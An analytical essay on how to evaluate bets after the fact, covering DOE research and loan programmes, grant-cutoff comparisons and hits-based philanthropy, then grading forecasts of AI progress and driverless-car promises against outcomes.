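In legislation funding energy research for fiscal year 2000, a US congressional subcommittee asked for a review of two Department of Energy research programmes, one on energy efficiency and one on fossil fuels. The programmes had run since 1978 and had cost $22.3 billion in total. The National Research Council's *Energy Research at DOE* (2001) examined 39 cases and estimated that these cases had produced about $41 billion in economic benefits, $30 billion from efficiency and $11 billion from fossil fuels. That is 1.8 times the cost of both programmes, the same ratio as in the example above.

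International Information Programs, a State Department information service, reported benefits of $40 billion and a cost of $13 billion, a ratio of about three to one. The $13 billion roughly matches the spending on the 39 cases alone. The lower-bound test should use $22.3 billion instead, because the cases left out may include many failures.

Nearly all the benefits of the efficiency programme came from three projects. One improved refrigerator compressors, another developed electronic ballasts, which control the current in fluorescent lamps, and the third developed a window coating that reduces heat loss.

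| Project | Department's research cost | Estimated net savings |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator compressors | $1.6 million | $7 billion |
| Electronic ballasts | $6 million | $15 billion |
| Low-emissivity glass | $4 million | $8 billion |
| Whole efficiency programme | $7.3 billion | about $30 billion |

The three cost the department $11.6 million, less than 0.2% of the efficiency budget. Someone who examined a random tenth of the spending could easily have missed all three and concluded that the programme was a waste.

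The fossil-fuel programme did much worse. Between 1978 and 1986 the department built large plants to make fuel from coal and shale, often going straight from the laboratory to a huge demonstration. Projects from those years cost $6.0 billion and returned $3.4 billion. Projects from the next 14 years cost $4.5 billion and returned $7.4 billion. The combined benefits of about $11 billion were less than the programme's whole budget of about $15 billion.

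The efficiency programme passes, the fossil-fuel programme fails, and the two together pass. A defender who decides which programmes to count after seeing these results can get the verdict they want, which is another case of the Texas sharpshooter fallacy. The safest grouping is one that existed beforehand, such as a line in the budget.

Environmental benefits might justify the fossil-fuel programme. The council put them at $60 billion to $90 billion for both programmes, much of it from a single effort to cut nitrogen oxides from power plants. But pollution has no agreed price, so a lower-bound test should use the lowest defensible one. For the efficiency projects, the council valued each tonne of sulphur dioxide avoided at between $100 and $7,500.

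Committee members who knew the programmes well chose the 17 efficiency cases, which covered only about a fifth of the efficiency budget. They picked the ballasts specifically to illustrate a high economic benefit. This selection does not undermine the lower-bound test. But the National Research Council also called the sample representative and applied its conclusions to the whole efficiency portfolio. That goes too far if it means the other four fifths of the budget produced equally high returns, since it would scale $30 billion up to $150 billion based on three projects the committee already knew about.

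### How much credit the department deserves

The review was stricter than most about what would have happened anyway. According to the National Research Council's *Framework for the Study*, the committee compared each invention with the next-best alternative on the market, not with what most people were using. It then assumed the department had brought each technology to market five years early. For low-emissivity glass, this assumption cut the savings from $37 billion to $8 billion. The committee also usually excluded spin-offs unrelated to a project's aims, because money spent elsewhere would have produced spin-offs too.

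The five-year head start was a rule of thumb and could be wrong. But the efficiency programme still covers its $7.3 billion cost if the department deserves credit for about a quarter of the $30 billion in savings. If savings are roughly proportional to the head start, the department needed to speed up the three technologies by only about 15 months.

The committee added up savings from different years without discounting them, and discounting leaves less room for error. If the savings came 15 years after the spending on average, a rate of 7% would reduce $30 billion to about $11 billion. The efficiency programme would then need credit for two thirds of the savings to pass, and the two programmes together would fail.

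Refrigerators now use less than a third of the electricity they did in 1974. The National Research Council attributed this to public and private research, rebates from electricity companies and legal efficiency standards. In most cases, it found no reliable way to work out the department's share of the credit. It also listed the 22 most important innovations in the two fields since 1978 and judged that the department had played an influential or dominant part in nine. Its members based this on their own opinions, but starting from important inventions rather than from the department's projects helps guard against giving the department too much credit.

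The department's own accounts were more generous than the review's. According to the review, the department's estimates for window coatings ignored the next-best technology, and its claims about the effect of its turbine research on commercial products were unjustified. Yet CleanTechnica's *Clean Energy Scores Highest Documented Rate of Return of Any Federal Program*, whose author had helped organize an earlier report on how well such spending paid, called the review "a stunning vindication". That description fits the efficiency bets, which probably paid off as a group, but not the review as a whole, which found that the early synthetic-fuel bets lost money and that the department had exaggerated.

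### Solyndra, Tesla and the rest of the loan book

The Department of Energy also lends money to companies with new energy technology, and two of its borrowers have become standard examples in arguments about public bets. In September 2009 the department guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, a maker of solar panels. Solyndra went bankrupt two years later, which cost taxpayers more than $500 million. In January 2010 the department lent $465 million to Tesla, which repaid it in May 2013, nine years early.

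Evaluators can fault the Solyndra loan guarantee on what officials could have known at the time, not only on its outcome. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy’s Loan Guarantee to Solyndra, Inc* (2015) describes a four-year investigation, which found that the company had given the department misleading information. The department had also overlooked signs that the information was unreliable.

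Tesla's repayment earned the government very little. InsideEVs' *Tesla Repays Entire DoE Loan, Taxpayers MAKE $26 Million On The Deal* estimated about $12 million in interest and $14 million in other payments, before subtracting the government's borrowing costs. It would take about 19 such loans to cover the loss on Solyndra. A venture capitalist can cover many losses with one company that grows a hundredfold, but a lender gets only interest however well the borrower does. A lending programme therefore needs a high repayment rate to avoid losing money.

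The Department of Energy's own lists can make that success rate look better than it is. *Advanced Vehicles & Components Projects* shows loans to Ford, Nissan and Tesla from 2009 and 2010, all repaid, and a later loan to a battery maker. It omits two vehicle makers that defaulted. Including them lowers the early success rate from three in three to three in five.

The vehicle loan programme looks much better when judged by the share of money lost instead of the share of borrowers that failed, because the failed loans were small. It has lost about $0.2 billion to defaults, or 1% of the money it paid out, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

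For the whole loan book, the Department of Energy's *Portfolio* gives these totals up to 30 September 2025:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Loans and guarantees issued | $94.0 billion |
| Money paid out | $49.0 billion |
| Principal repaid | $17.3 billion |
| Interest received | $6.2 billion |
| Actual and estimated losses | $1.03 billion |

The losses come to 2.1% of the money paid out, and Solyndra alone accounts for about half of them. But roughly $31 billion of the money paid out had been neither repaid nor lost. Of the principal that had been either repaid or lost, about 5.6% was lost. The final rate could be lower or higher, depending on the loans still outstanding.

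The government had to borrow the money it lent, so any profit has to be calculated after subtracting the interest it paid as well as its losses on the loans. ClearPath's *Energy Dominance Financing 101* subtracts only the losses, which it puts at 1.1%, from interest received of 6.6%, or $6.2 billion, and calls the difference "a net gain for taxpayers". A smaller problem is that ClearPath describes these percentages as shares of the money that has gone out, but they match the totals only as shares of the $94 billion in loans issued.

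The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, had warned about the same mistake ten years earlier. Its *DOE Loan Programs* (2015) explains that several newspapers had mistaken $5 billion in expected interest for profit. The official measure is the credit subsidy cost, which is what the government expects to pay out minus what it expects to get back, after discounting both. In November 2014 it was $2.21 billion on a portfolio of about $28 billion, so the programme was expected to lose about 8 cents per dollar. Administration cost another $312 million, of which borrowers' fees covered $196 million.

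These estimates are also a fairer test of the officials' judgement than either Solyndra or Tesla, because the law requires the department to estimate the cost of each loan when it makes it. Officials initially expected the loans to cost $4.49 billion. By November 2014, according to GAO, borrowers on five of the 30 projects had defaulted, yet the expected cost had halved. The officials had therefore not been too optimistic overall, although the improvement is weak evidence of skill because most of it came from a better credit rating for one loan.

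None of these figures measures what the programme achieved. Repayment shows that the bet cost little, but it doesn't show that the loan did any good. Ford repaid $5.9 billion, but a company of its size might have modernized its factories without the government. The safest borrowers could often have raised money elsewhere. RTTNews' *Tesla Motors Repays $465 Mln Federal Loan Nine Years Early* reports that Tesla raised about $1 billion from investors the week before it repaid its loan, but it was a much riskier company in 2010. The benefit of lending to Tesla could be far larger than $26 million if the loan saved the company, or close to zero if private lenders would have stepped in.

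Many newer loans may never have a result to judge. In January 2026 the Department of Energy announced that it was restructuring, revising or cancelling more than $83.6 billion of the loans and commitments made under President Biden. A complete record should list the cancelled loans separately, since they neither succeeded nor failed.

### Comparing applicants at the funding line

Evaluators can estimate a grant's effect by comparing applicants who only just got funding with those who only just missed it. Suppose an agency ranks 30 firms and has money for ten. The tenth and eleventh firms are probably about equally good, so if tenth-place firms do better than eleventh-place firms over many such competitions, the grant is the likely reason. Comparing all the winners with all the losers would be misleading, because the reviewers may have picked the better firms.

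The economist Sabrina Howell used this method in *Financing Innovation*, a 2017 study of the Department of Energy's grants to small businesses. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition, but the budget determined how many won, so they could not easily move the cutoff to help a favourite. Howell compared firms just above and just below the cutoff. A first-stage grant of about $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from about 10% to 19%, and led to more patents and revenue. The second-stage grants, of about $1 million, had much weaker effects.

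At these rates, 100 first-stage grants cost $15 million, and 19 of the firms go on to raise venture capital. Ten of them would have raised it without a grant, so the agency deserves credit for nine, or 47%, at about $1.7 million each. An agency writing its own history might still claim all 19. If the same 47% applied to our 40-project programme, the programme would fail, because it needed 56%.

Venture capital isn't a benefit to society in itself, though. Investors who back a grant winner may have less money for its rivals, in which case the country gains less than the comparison suggests. The comparison can also understate the grant's effect if the losing firms learn from the winner's research and catch up. Howell's results come from firms near the funding cutoff, and the strongest applicants may have needed the money less.

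The method can't detect very rare successes. If one grant in a thousand produces something like the electronic ballast, a few hundred firms on each side of the line will probably include no such success. To assess a single great success, a judge has to look at competing work instead. If another laboratory had a working version 18 months later without public money, the agency probably brought the technology forward by about 18 months, and the judge can credit it only with the savings from that period.

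### Hits-based giving

Some philanthropists deliberately look for rare successes. Karnofsky described this approach in *Hits-based Giving*, a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He wrote that the foundation was open to work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. He compared this to venture capital. His historical examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's funding of crop research that helped to start the Green Revolution, and the heiress Katharine McCormick's funding of much of the early research on the contraceptive pill. He argued that a funder who insists on strong evidence and expert agreement will tend to miss such chances.

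Both examples are famous successes, so they show that a grant can do enormous good but not how often grants do. The Green Revolution may well have been worth more than everything the Rockefeller Foundation ever spent. That would be a good argument for the foundation's record, but little evidence of how well a new foundation with different staff would do.

Critics can also object that no run of failures could refute the approach. A foundation whose first 100 grants all fail can answer that it expected most of them to fail and that the next one may succeed enough to make up for the rest, but a foundation with terrible judgement could say the same. Karnofsky recognized that such decisions can look like overconfidence, and wanted the people making them to know their subject very well, but outsiders can't easily check whether they do.

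The best reply is that a claim about rare hits is still a claim about how often they happen. Once the foundation states its odds, failures count against it. If the grants are independent, the chance of having no hits at all is:

| Stated chance that a grant is a hit | No hits in 50 grants | No hits in 100 grants | No hits in 300 grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
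| 5% | 8% | 0.6% | below 0.01% |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 74% |

A foundation that gave each grant a 5% chance of success would struggle to explain 100 failures in a row, while one that estimated 0.1% could fail for decades without contradicting its estimate. But the second foundation would have to argue that a typical success is worth more than 1,000 times the cost of a grant, and critics could dispute that immediately. If many of the grants depend on the same idea, a long run of failures is less surprising, but it is also a reason to doubt the idea.

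The objection therefore holds against a foundation that is vague about its odds, because it can always say afterwards that it expected one success in a thousand. To rule this out, the foundation would have to make three commitments in advance.

Before making a grant, a foundation can write down what would count as a hit, how likely it is and roughly how much it would be worth. The Department of Energy already has to do something similar for its loans. Open Philanthropy's staff have attached probabilities to many predictions about their grants, and in 2022 the foundation reported that those it had scored were fairly well calibrated. However, many such predictions concern the next few years of a grantee's work, so they are a better test of whether staff know their grantees than of whether they can spot a future Green Revolution.

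The final results of a grant may take decades, but reviewers can judge a programme sooner by checking earlier steps, which succeed more often. Suppose a foundation estimates that each of its 50 grants has a 5% chance of a major success and a 60% chance of producing a working prototype within three years. It should then expect about 30 prototypes in that time. If it gets 15, its judgement was almost certainly poor, even though it is too early to assess the major successes.

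The National Research Council thought a research programme without any failures was too cautious, but it also wanted the department to set milestones and stop projects that missed them. It cited magnetohydrodynamics, a way of generating electricity by passing hot, electrically charged gas through a magnetic field, as a warning. The department spent $1.02 billion on the programme, which produced no direct benefits. Congress provided almost 45% of that money between 1982 and 1993, although the department requested funding only once in those years. A review date therefore does little unless it binds whoever controls the money. The council added that fixed milestones may not suit exploratory research. For that kind of work, a foundation could instead set a date for outside experts to judge whether the research still deserves support.

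A foundation has to publish a full list of its grants, including the failures and the cancelled grants, with the amounts, or nobody can calculate a hit rate or apply the lower-bound test. Ideally it would also keep a ranked record of the applicants it turned down, even if it showed the names only to independent researchers. The researchers could then compare the lowest-ranked applicants who were funded with the highest-ranked who were not, and estimate how much of the foundation's success would have happened without it.

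## A worked case: bets on fast progress in artificial intelligence

People have bet on fast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) in three main ways. Some forecast what AI systems would be able to do by a certain date, some paid for research programmes, and some promised customers a product such as a driverless car. Someone who says "the optimists were right about AI" could mean any of these groups. Here, an optimist is anyone who expected fast progress, including people who feared it.

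### The early forecasts

In a lecture in 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, made four predictions for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints them:

- A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
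- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, "or of qualitative statements".

The predictions about chess and mathematics had failed by 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so the event predicted for chess did happen, but 30 years after the forecast's ten-year deadline. Whether the prediction about music came true depends on which critics one asks. The prediction about psychology could hardly fail, because psychologists already stated many of their theories in words.

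In an email exchange about the source of the chess prediction (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. He had made a bolder prediction in 1965, when he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". Machines could not do all human work in 1985 and still can't, and AGIRecord, a website that tracks such predictions, marks this one incorrect.

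Sceptics often quote Simon because he was both eminent and wrong, but he was one of many forecasters. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of about 1,300 public predictions, made by 2018, of when human-level AI would arrive. If the predicted dates were spread evenly over 50 years, 26 would fall in each year. Whenever human-level AI arrives, some people will therefore probably have named the exact year by luck.

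*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarizes a study by Kaj Sotala and Stuart Armstrong, who organized the scoring of Kurzweil's forecasts, of 95 predictions about when AI would arrive. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts. A large share of the predictions put the arrival of AI 15 to 25 years away, and anyone who keeps repeating such a prediction will eventually be right.

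### A gold medal that few expected

Several more recent forecasters stated probabilities in advance for the same event, so their forecasts are easier to compare. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and a Google DeepMind system both reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school students. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's description of the conditions: two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet access, and proofs in ordinary language.

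Three years earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had run a tournament for 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the chances they assigned to a gold medal by 2025. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on the risks of AI, had publicly disagreed about the same event, and Christiano recorded both positions in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

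| Forecaster | Stated chance of a gold medal by 2025 | Chance relative to the superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 1 |
| Christiano | 8% | 3.5 |
| Specialists in the tournament | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 7.0 |

Nobody in the table expected the medal. Even Yudkowsky's figure was about five to one against it, so the forecasters can claim only to have judged the odds better than someone else, not to have predicted the result. The result favours Yudkowsky over Christiano by 2 to 1 and over the superforecasters by 7 to 1.

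Christiano had written in advance that if he lost, Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit, meaning that the odds in Yudkowsky's favour would double. Without a gold medal, Christiano would have got only about an eighth of a bit, because he had put the chance of that outcome at 92% and Yudkowsky had put it almost as high, at 84%. Christiano also expected that losing would raise his estimate of the chance of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. But he warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about theorem proving, a field he had never worked in.

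The terms left some room for argument because the challenge on which they based the bet required developers to publish the AI's code before the contest, and OpenAI had not done so. But Yudkowsky had objected to that condition in the original exchange and restated his forecast as one about technical capability. He did this years before the result, so he wasn't moving the target to fit it. Christiano later confirmed the outcome, and a prediction market on the question paid out to those who bet on a gold medal.

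Christiano also made a forecast that people mention less often, giving a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem, usually the sixth, in any year up to 2025. Google DeepMind's system scored 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), and neither it nor OpenAI's system solved the sixth problem. Christiano had said that a gold medal without the hardest problem would change his mind somewhat less.

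Forecasters in the tournament also predicted language models' scores on three written tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts. Specialists put the chances of the scores that models actually achieved at 21%, 25% and 44%, and superforecasters put them at 9%, 7% and 20%. If these three results and the gold medal were independent, they would together favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But all four depended largely on how fast language models improved, and if they amount to a single observation, they favour the specialists by only about 3 to 1.

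Over all 38 questions that had closed, the specialists and the other group were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a formula that assumed no change. Both groups greatly overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the specialists' median forecast was 0.60 million. Expecting fast progress worked in AI but would have been a poor rule for technology as a whole.

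### Two scenarios by the same forecaster

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) splits the story's account of 2022 to 2024 into 35 claims and marks 19 of them (54%) totally correct. The share fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024.

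One person did the grading in about an hour, mostly by intuition. The summary table lists eight partly correct and six incorrect claims, but its yearly rows add up to nine and seven. Some claims were easy to get right, such as "The hype is building". The grader counted Kokotajlo's claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the most impressive hits. But the journalist Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, listed the same claim among the things that didn't happen, because developers trained some bigger models.

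Kokotajlo told Collier that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years". He had expected much more AI-generated propaganda, and an end to the chip shortage by 2024. Some of his other forecasts were too cautious. For example, he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots in 2026, but the number is over a billion.

Others have told the story less carefully. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says Kokotajlo "got it all right", then corrects this to "not literally all" and lists some misses. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, co-wrote Kokotajlo's next scenario.

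The essay's success may be partly a selection effect, since few people would have graded a forgotten 2021 essay whose predictions had failed. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a better test, because Kokotajlo was already well known when it appeared. The scenario described AI taking over AI research and becoming superhuman during 2027, and it gave figures for the earlier months that readers could check.

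Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The largest company's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above their forecast of $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rose from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025, below the 85% they had forecast.

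The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging over topics gives between 58% and 66%, while averaging over single predictions gives 75%. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organization, explains in a footnote that seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. The forecasters preferred the average over topics, which gave them the lower score.

In August 2026 they raised their estimate to between 70% and 90%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that they had removed some older predictions from the list, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. That is reasonable for estimating how fast AI is advancing now, but anyone scoring the forecast should keep those predictions, since the one for SWE-bench was one of the clearest misses. Progress had also sped up, so the shorter list probably explains only part of the rise. The update also concedes that the Chinese government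 had not merged the country's AI projects, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario, and that public concern had grown much less than forecast.

The scenario's main claim is still open. Its authors added a note in November 2025 saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year, not their median. The most likely year can differ from the median and may have only a modest probability. If 2027 passes without superhuman AI, a judge should use the probability they published for it in April 2025, not their later forecasts. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can take over a leading company's programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

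### The case for the optimists

The optimists' best argument is that they disagreed with most experts, put dates on their forecasts and were repeatedly right. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while those who had expected too much were mostly company leaders.

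The clearest examples come from mathematics. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most forecasters on his panel, but the score had reached 94% by September 2026. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were surveyed about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

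AI models can also complete longer tasks without help. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. That length was about one hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put it at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. Revenue has also grown faster than superforecasters expected. They thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they passed $100 billion in July.

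Todd judges the company leaders' timelines too leniently. He writes that a reader would have done well to assume that what they promised within six months would take six to 18. The upper end of that range is three times as long as promised.

### The case that the record is selected

Others have graded AI forecasts over much the same period and found most too optimistic. *2025 in AI predictions* evaluates 12 forecasts about 2025 and finds one correct and one partly correct. The failures include Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. One of the failed forecasts was too pessimistic. The only clear success came from Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, who said that no AI system would pass more than four of the hard tasks on a list.

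The main difference lies in how the graders found their forecasts.

| Source | Forecasts included | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | four AI questions put to tournament participants in 2022 | progress faster than either group expected |
| Epoch AI | questions answered by 421 people about 2025 | close on most benchmarks, far too low on revenue |
| *2025 in AI predictions* | notable public forecasts about 2025 | 1 of 12 correct |
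| AI Forecast Ledger | the "loudest" public forecasts | 1 of 5 correct |
| State of AI Report | all its own forecasts since 2018 | 48% correct |

*2025 in AI predictions* acknowledges that a list of notable forecasts favours dramatic ones. In a survey, everyone answers the same questions, including people who would never have made a public forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same respondents expected three leading companies to have revenue of $16 billion a year, but it reached $30.4 billion.

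It also matters when the forecasts are graded. Suppose 100 people forecast how long AI will take to pass a certain test. Ten say one year, 20 say three years and 70 say ten years, and AI passes after three. After one year, only the ten shortest forecasts have come due, and all ten are wrong, so forecasters seem to expect progress too soon. After three years, the 70 are known to be wrong as well, and the typical forecaster was too cautious.

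Something similar happened with the Millennium problems. Aidan McLau, one of the forecasters in *2025 in AI predictions*, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve one in 2025. None did, and at the end of 2025 the researchers who had said 2054 looked more sensible. Nine months later, their forecast seemed 28 years too late. Marcus, who had been right about the hard tasks, had dismissed a similar forecast about mathematics as "pure fantasy".

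A sceptic can also object that many of the optimists' successes should count as one. Test scores, task lengths and revenue all rose because the same models improved. Todd writes that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue, and that many of his forecasts were too low because he assumed it might not. Someone who simply guessed that it would continue would have been right about nearly everything. A hundred such forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as two independent ones.

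Several people can also take credit for the same event. Four of the records concern the same Olympiad gold medal. It is AI Forecast Ledger's only success, it also appears in the Christiano–Yudkowsky disagreement and the 2022 tournament, and *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* records another bet on it.

Some graders give a forecast credit before its deadline. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight predictions from an essay that forecast human-level AI by 2027. It marks three as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade and one as wrong, which is the only final result so far.

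Selection explains why the loudest optimists look bad and the most famous ones look too good, but it doesn't explain the survey results. The surveyors set their questions in advance, and the typical expert still expected less progress than occurred. People who gave rapid progress a substantial probability were vindicated in the second sense, since they judged the odds better than the consensus did between 2022 and 2026. In the first sense, their forecasts of what AI could do have often been vindicated, but forecasts of sudden effects on work have not. One forecaster expected an AI agent to replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months in 2025, while most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

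It is too early to say whether such forecasts succeed overall, because the boldest concern the next decade. Accuracy on short-term questions is little help in judging them. In the tournament, people's accuracy on the questions settled so far was almost uncorrelated with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. Among Epoch's 421 forecasters, those who expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later.

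### Research programmes that lost

In the 1980s, governments and companies put large sums into AI that reasoned from facts and rules written by people. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build highly parallel computers for this kind of reasoning, using logic programming. It cost about $400 million and failed commercially. The United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent $1 billion on chips, software and AI between 1983 and 1993.

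In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Its staff have entered millions of facts and rules but have not produced a machine with general common sense. Many companies bought expert systems, programs that apply the rules a human specialist would use. One such system checked customers' orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and saved the company an estimated $25 million a year. But expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules didn't cover, and the market shrank in the late 1980s.

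Neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units, received much less attention for most of that time. All the leading AI systems of 2026 use them. Early supporters of neural networks can therefore say that their prediction came true.

It is less clear that they had judged the odds well. Neural networks had embarrassing failures too. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected an early version to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. Interest collapsed around 1970, revived in the 1980s and faded again in the 1990s, before networks began to win image-recognition contests in 2012. Under the ten-year limit Japan set for its Fifth Generation project, neural networks would have been judged a failure several times. Japan's next large computing project, which began in 1992, did include neural networks, but the computers of the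 time were too slow for the kind that later succeeded.

A fairer comparison gives both approaches the same amount of time. Cyc began in 1984, and the modern method of training neural networks became widely known in 1986. After about forty years, neural networks have done far better. But they needed fast graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games, and huge amounts of text and images from the internet. A supporter in 1986 could hardly have known that both would become available. Few supporters wrote down probabilities, so we can't tell whether they foresaw the outcome or were merely persistent.

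Whether funding AI research paid off depends on all the programmes together, and the losing ones overlapped somewhat with the winner. The Strategic Computing Initiative, for example, also supported research on self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, where a small neural network learned to steer a van in the late 1980s. The revenue of today's AI companies is hundreds of times what the Fifth Generation project cost, but that comparison leaves out the companies' own enormous costs and how much of the progress would have happened without public money.

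Scaling is a newer and narrower bet. Its supporters argued, mostly from about 2020, that neural networks would keep improving if developers made them larger and used more data and computing power to train them. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a review of Ajeya Cotra's and Tom Davidson's well-known forecasts, which were based on this idea. According to the review, the forecasts were close on company spending and the price of computing, but they expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at the first rate and 243-fold at the second.

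People who say scaling was vindicated sometimes widen the target. In 2020, "scaling" mainly meant larger networks and longer training on text. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated, with great uncertainty, that no company did a substantially larger training run in the year after February 2025, yet models improved rapidly. Todd credits four sources of progress: training on text, learning by trial and error, giving models more time to reason, and software that lets them act as agents. All four use more computing power, so the broad idea of scaling has held up well. A judge should check what a supporter meant by scaling before giving them credit for all four.

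Investors who funded scaling don't yet know whether they will make money. High revenue supports their forecasts of demand, but their return also depends on how much the companies spend to earn that revenue, how long expensive chips stay useful and what price the investors paid for their shares. Most of these bets are still unresolved, so anyone judging them should estimate a range of values, as for the unsold companies in a venture portfolio.

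### Driverless cars

Companies have promised driverless cars since long before they could deliver them. Some of the best-known promises are:

| Who promised, and when | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | ordinary people would experience driverless cars within five years | rides with a safety driver in 2017, and without one for the general public in 2020 |
| Ford, 2016 | fully autonomous cars in a ride service in 2021 | no such service; its partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
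| General Motors, 2017 | a commercial service in large cities in 2019 | first public driverless rides in 2022; the company stopped funding the service in 2024 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019 | more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | none in 2020 |

Whether Brin kept his promise depends on how its words are read. Google's project, now the company Waymo, gave its first rides to selected members of the public in 2017, with an employee at the wheel as a backup. On a loose reading, Brin was exactly on time. If "driverless" means that nobody is at the wheel, he was about three years late, and if "ordinary people" means people in most cities, the promise has not yet been met.

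Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that Waymo's cars now give more than half a million rides a week. Waymo found that over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. But in November California barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, though its cars continued to run on city streets.

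People who said that driverless cars would never work were therefore wrong, and so were most of those who promised them by a certain date. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay was otherwise optimistic, but he was too pessimistic about driverless cars. He told Collier he had forecast "no self-driving cars".

The four promises in the table are famous, so we can't use them to estimate how often such promises fail. A better sampling frame would be the list of companies with permits to test self-driving cars in California, which had more than 60 entries in 2019. A researcher could look up what each company had promised and whether it ever carried a paying passenger without a driver.

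Even Waymo's success doesn't yet show that the industry's bets paid off. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that companies had spent about $100 billion on self-driving cars, as estimated by the consultancy McKinsey. At an assumed $20 a ride, half a million rides a week would bring in about $520 million a year, before the cost of running the cars. The industry would need to earn far more than that to recover its spending, though it still could if the service keeps growing. Passengers may gain much more than the companies, especially if the cars prevent as many injuries as Waymo's figures suggest.
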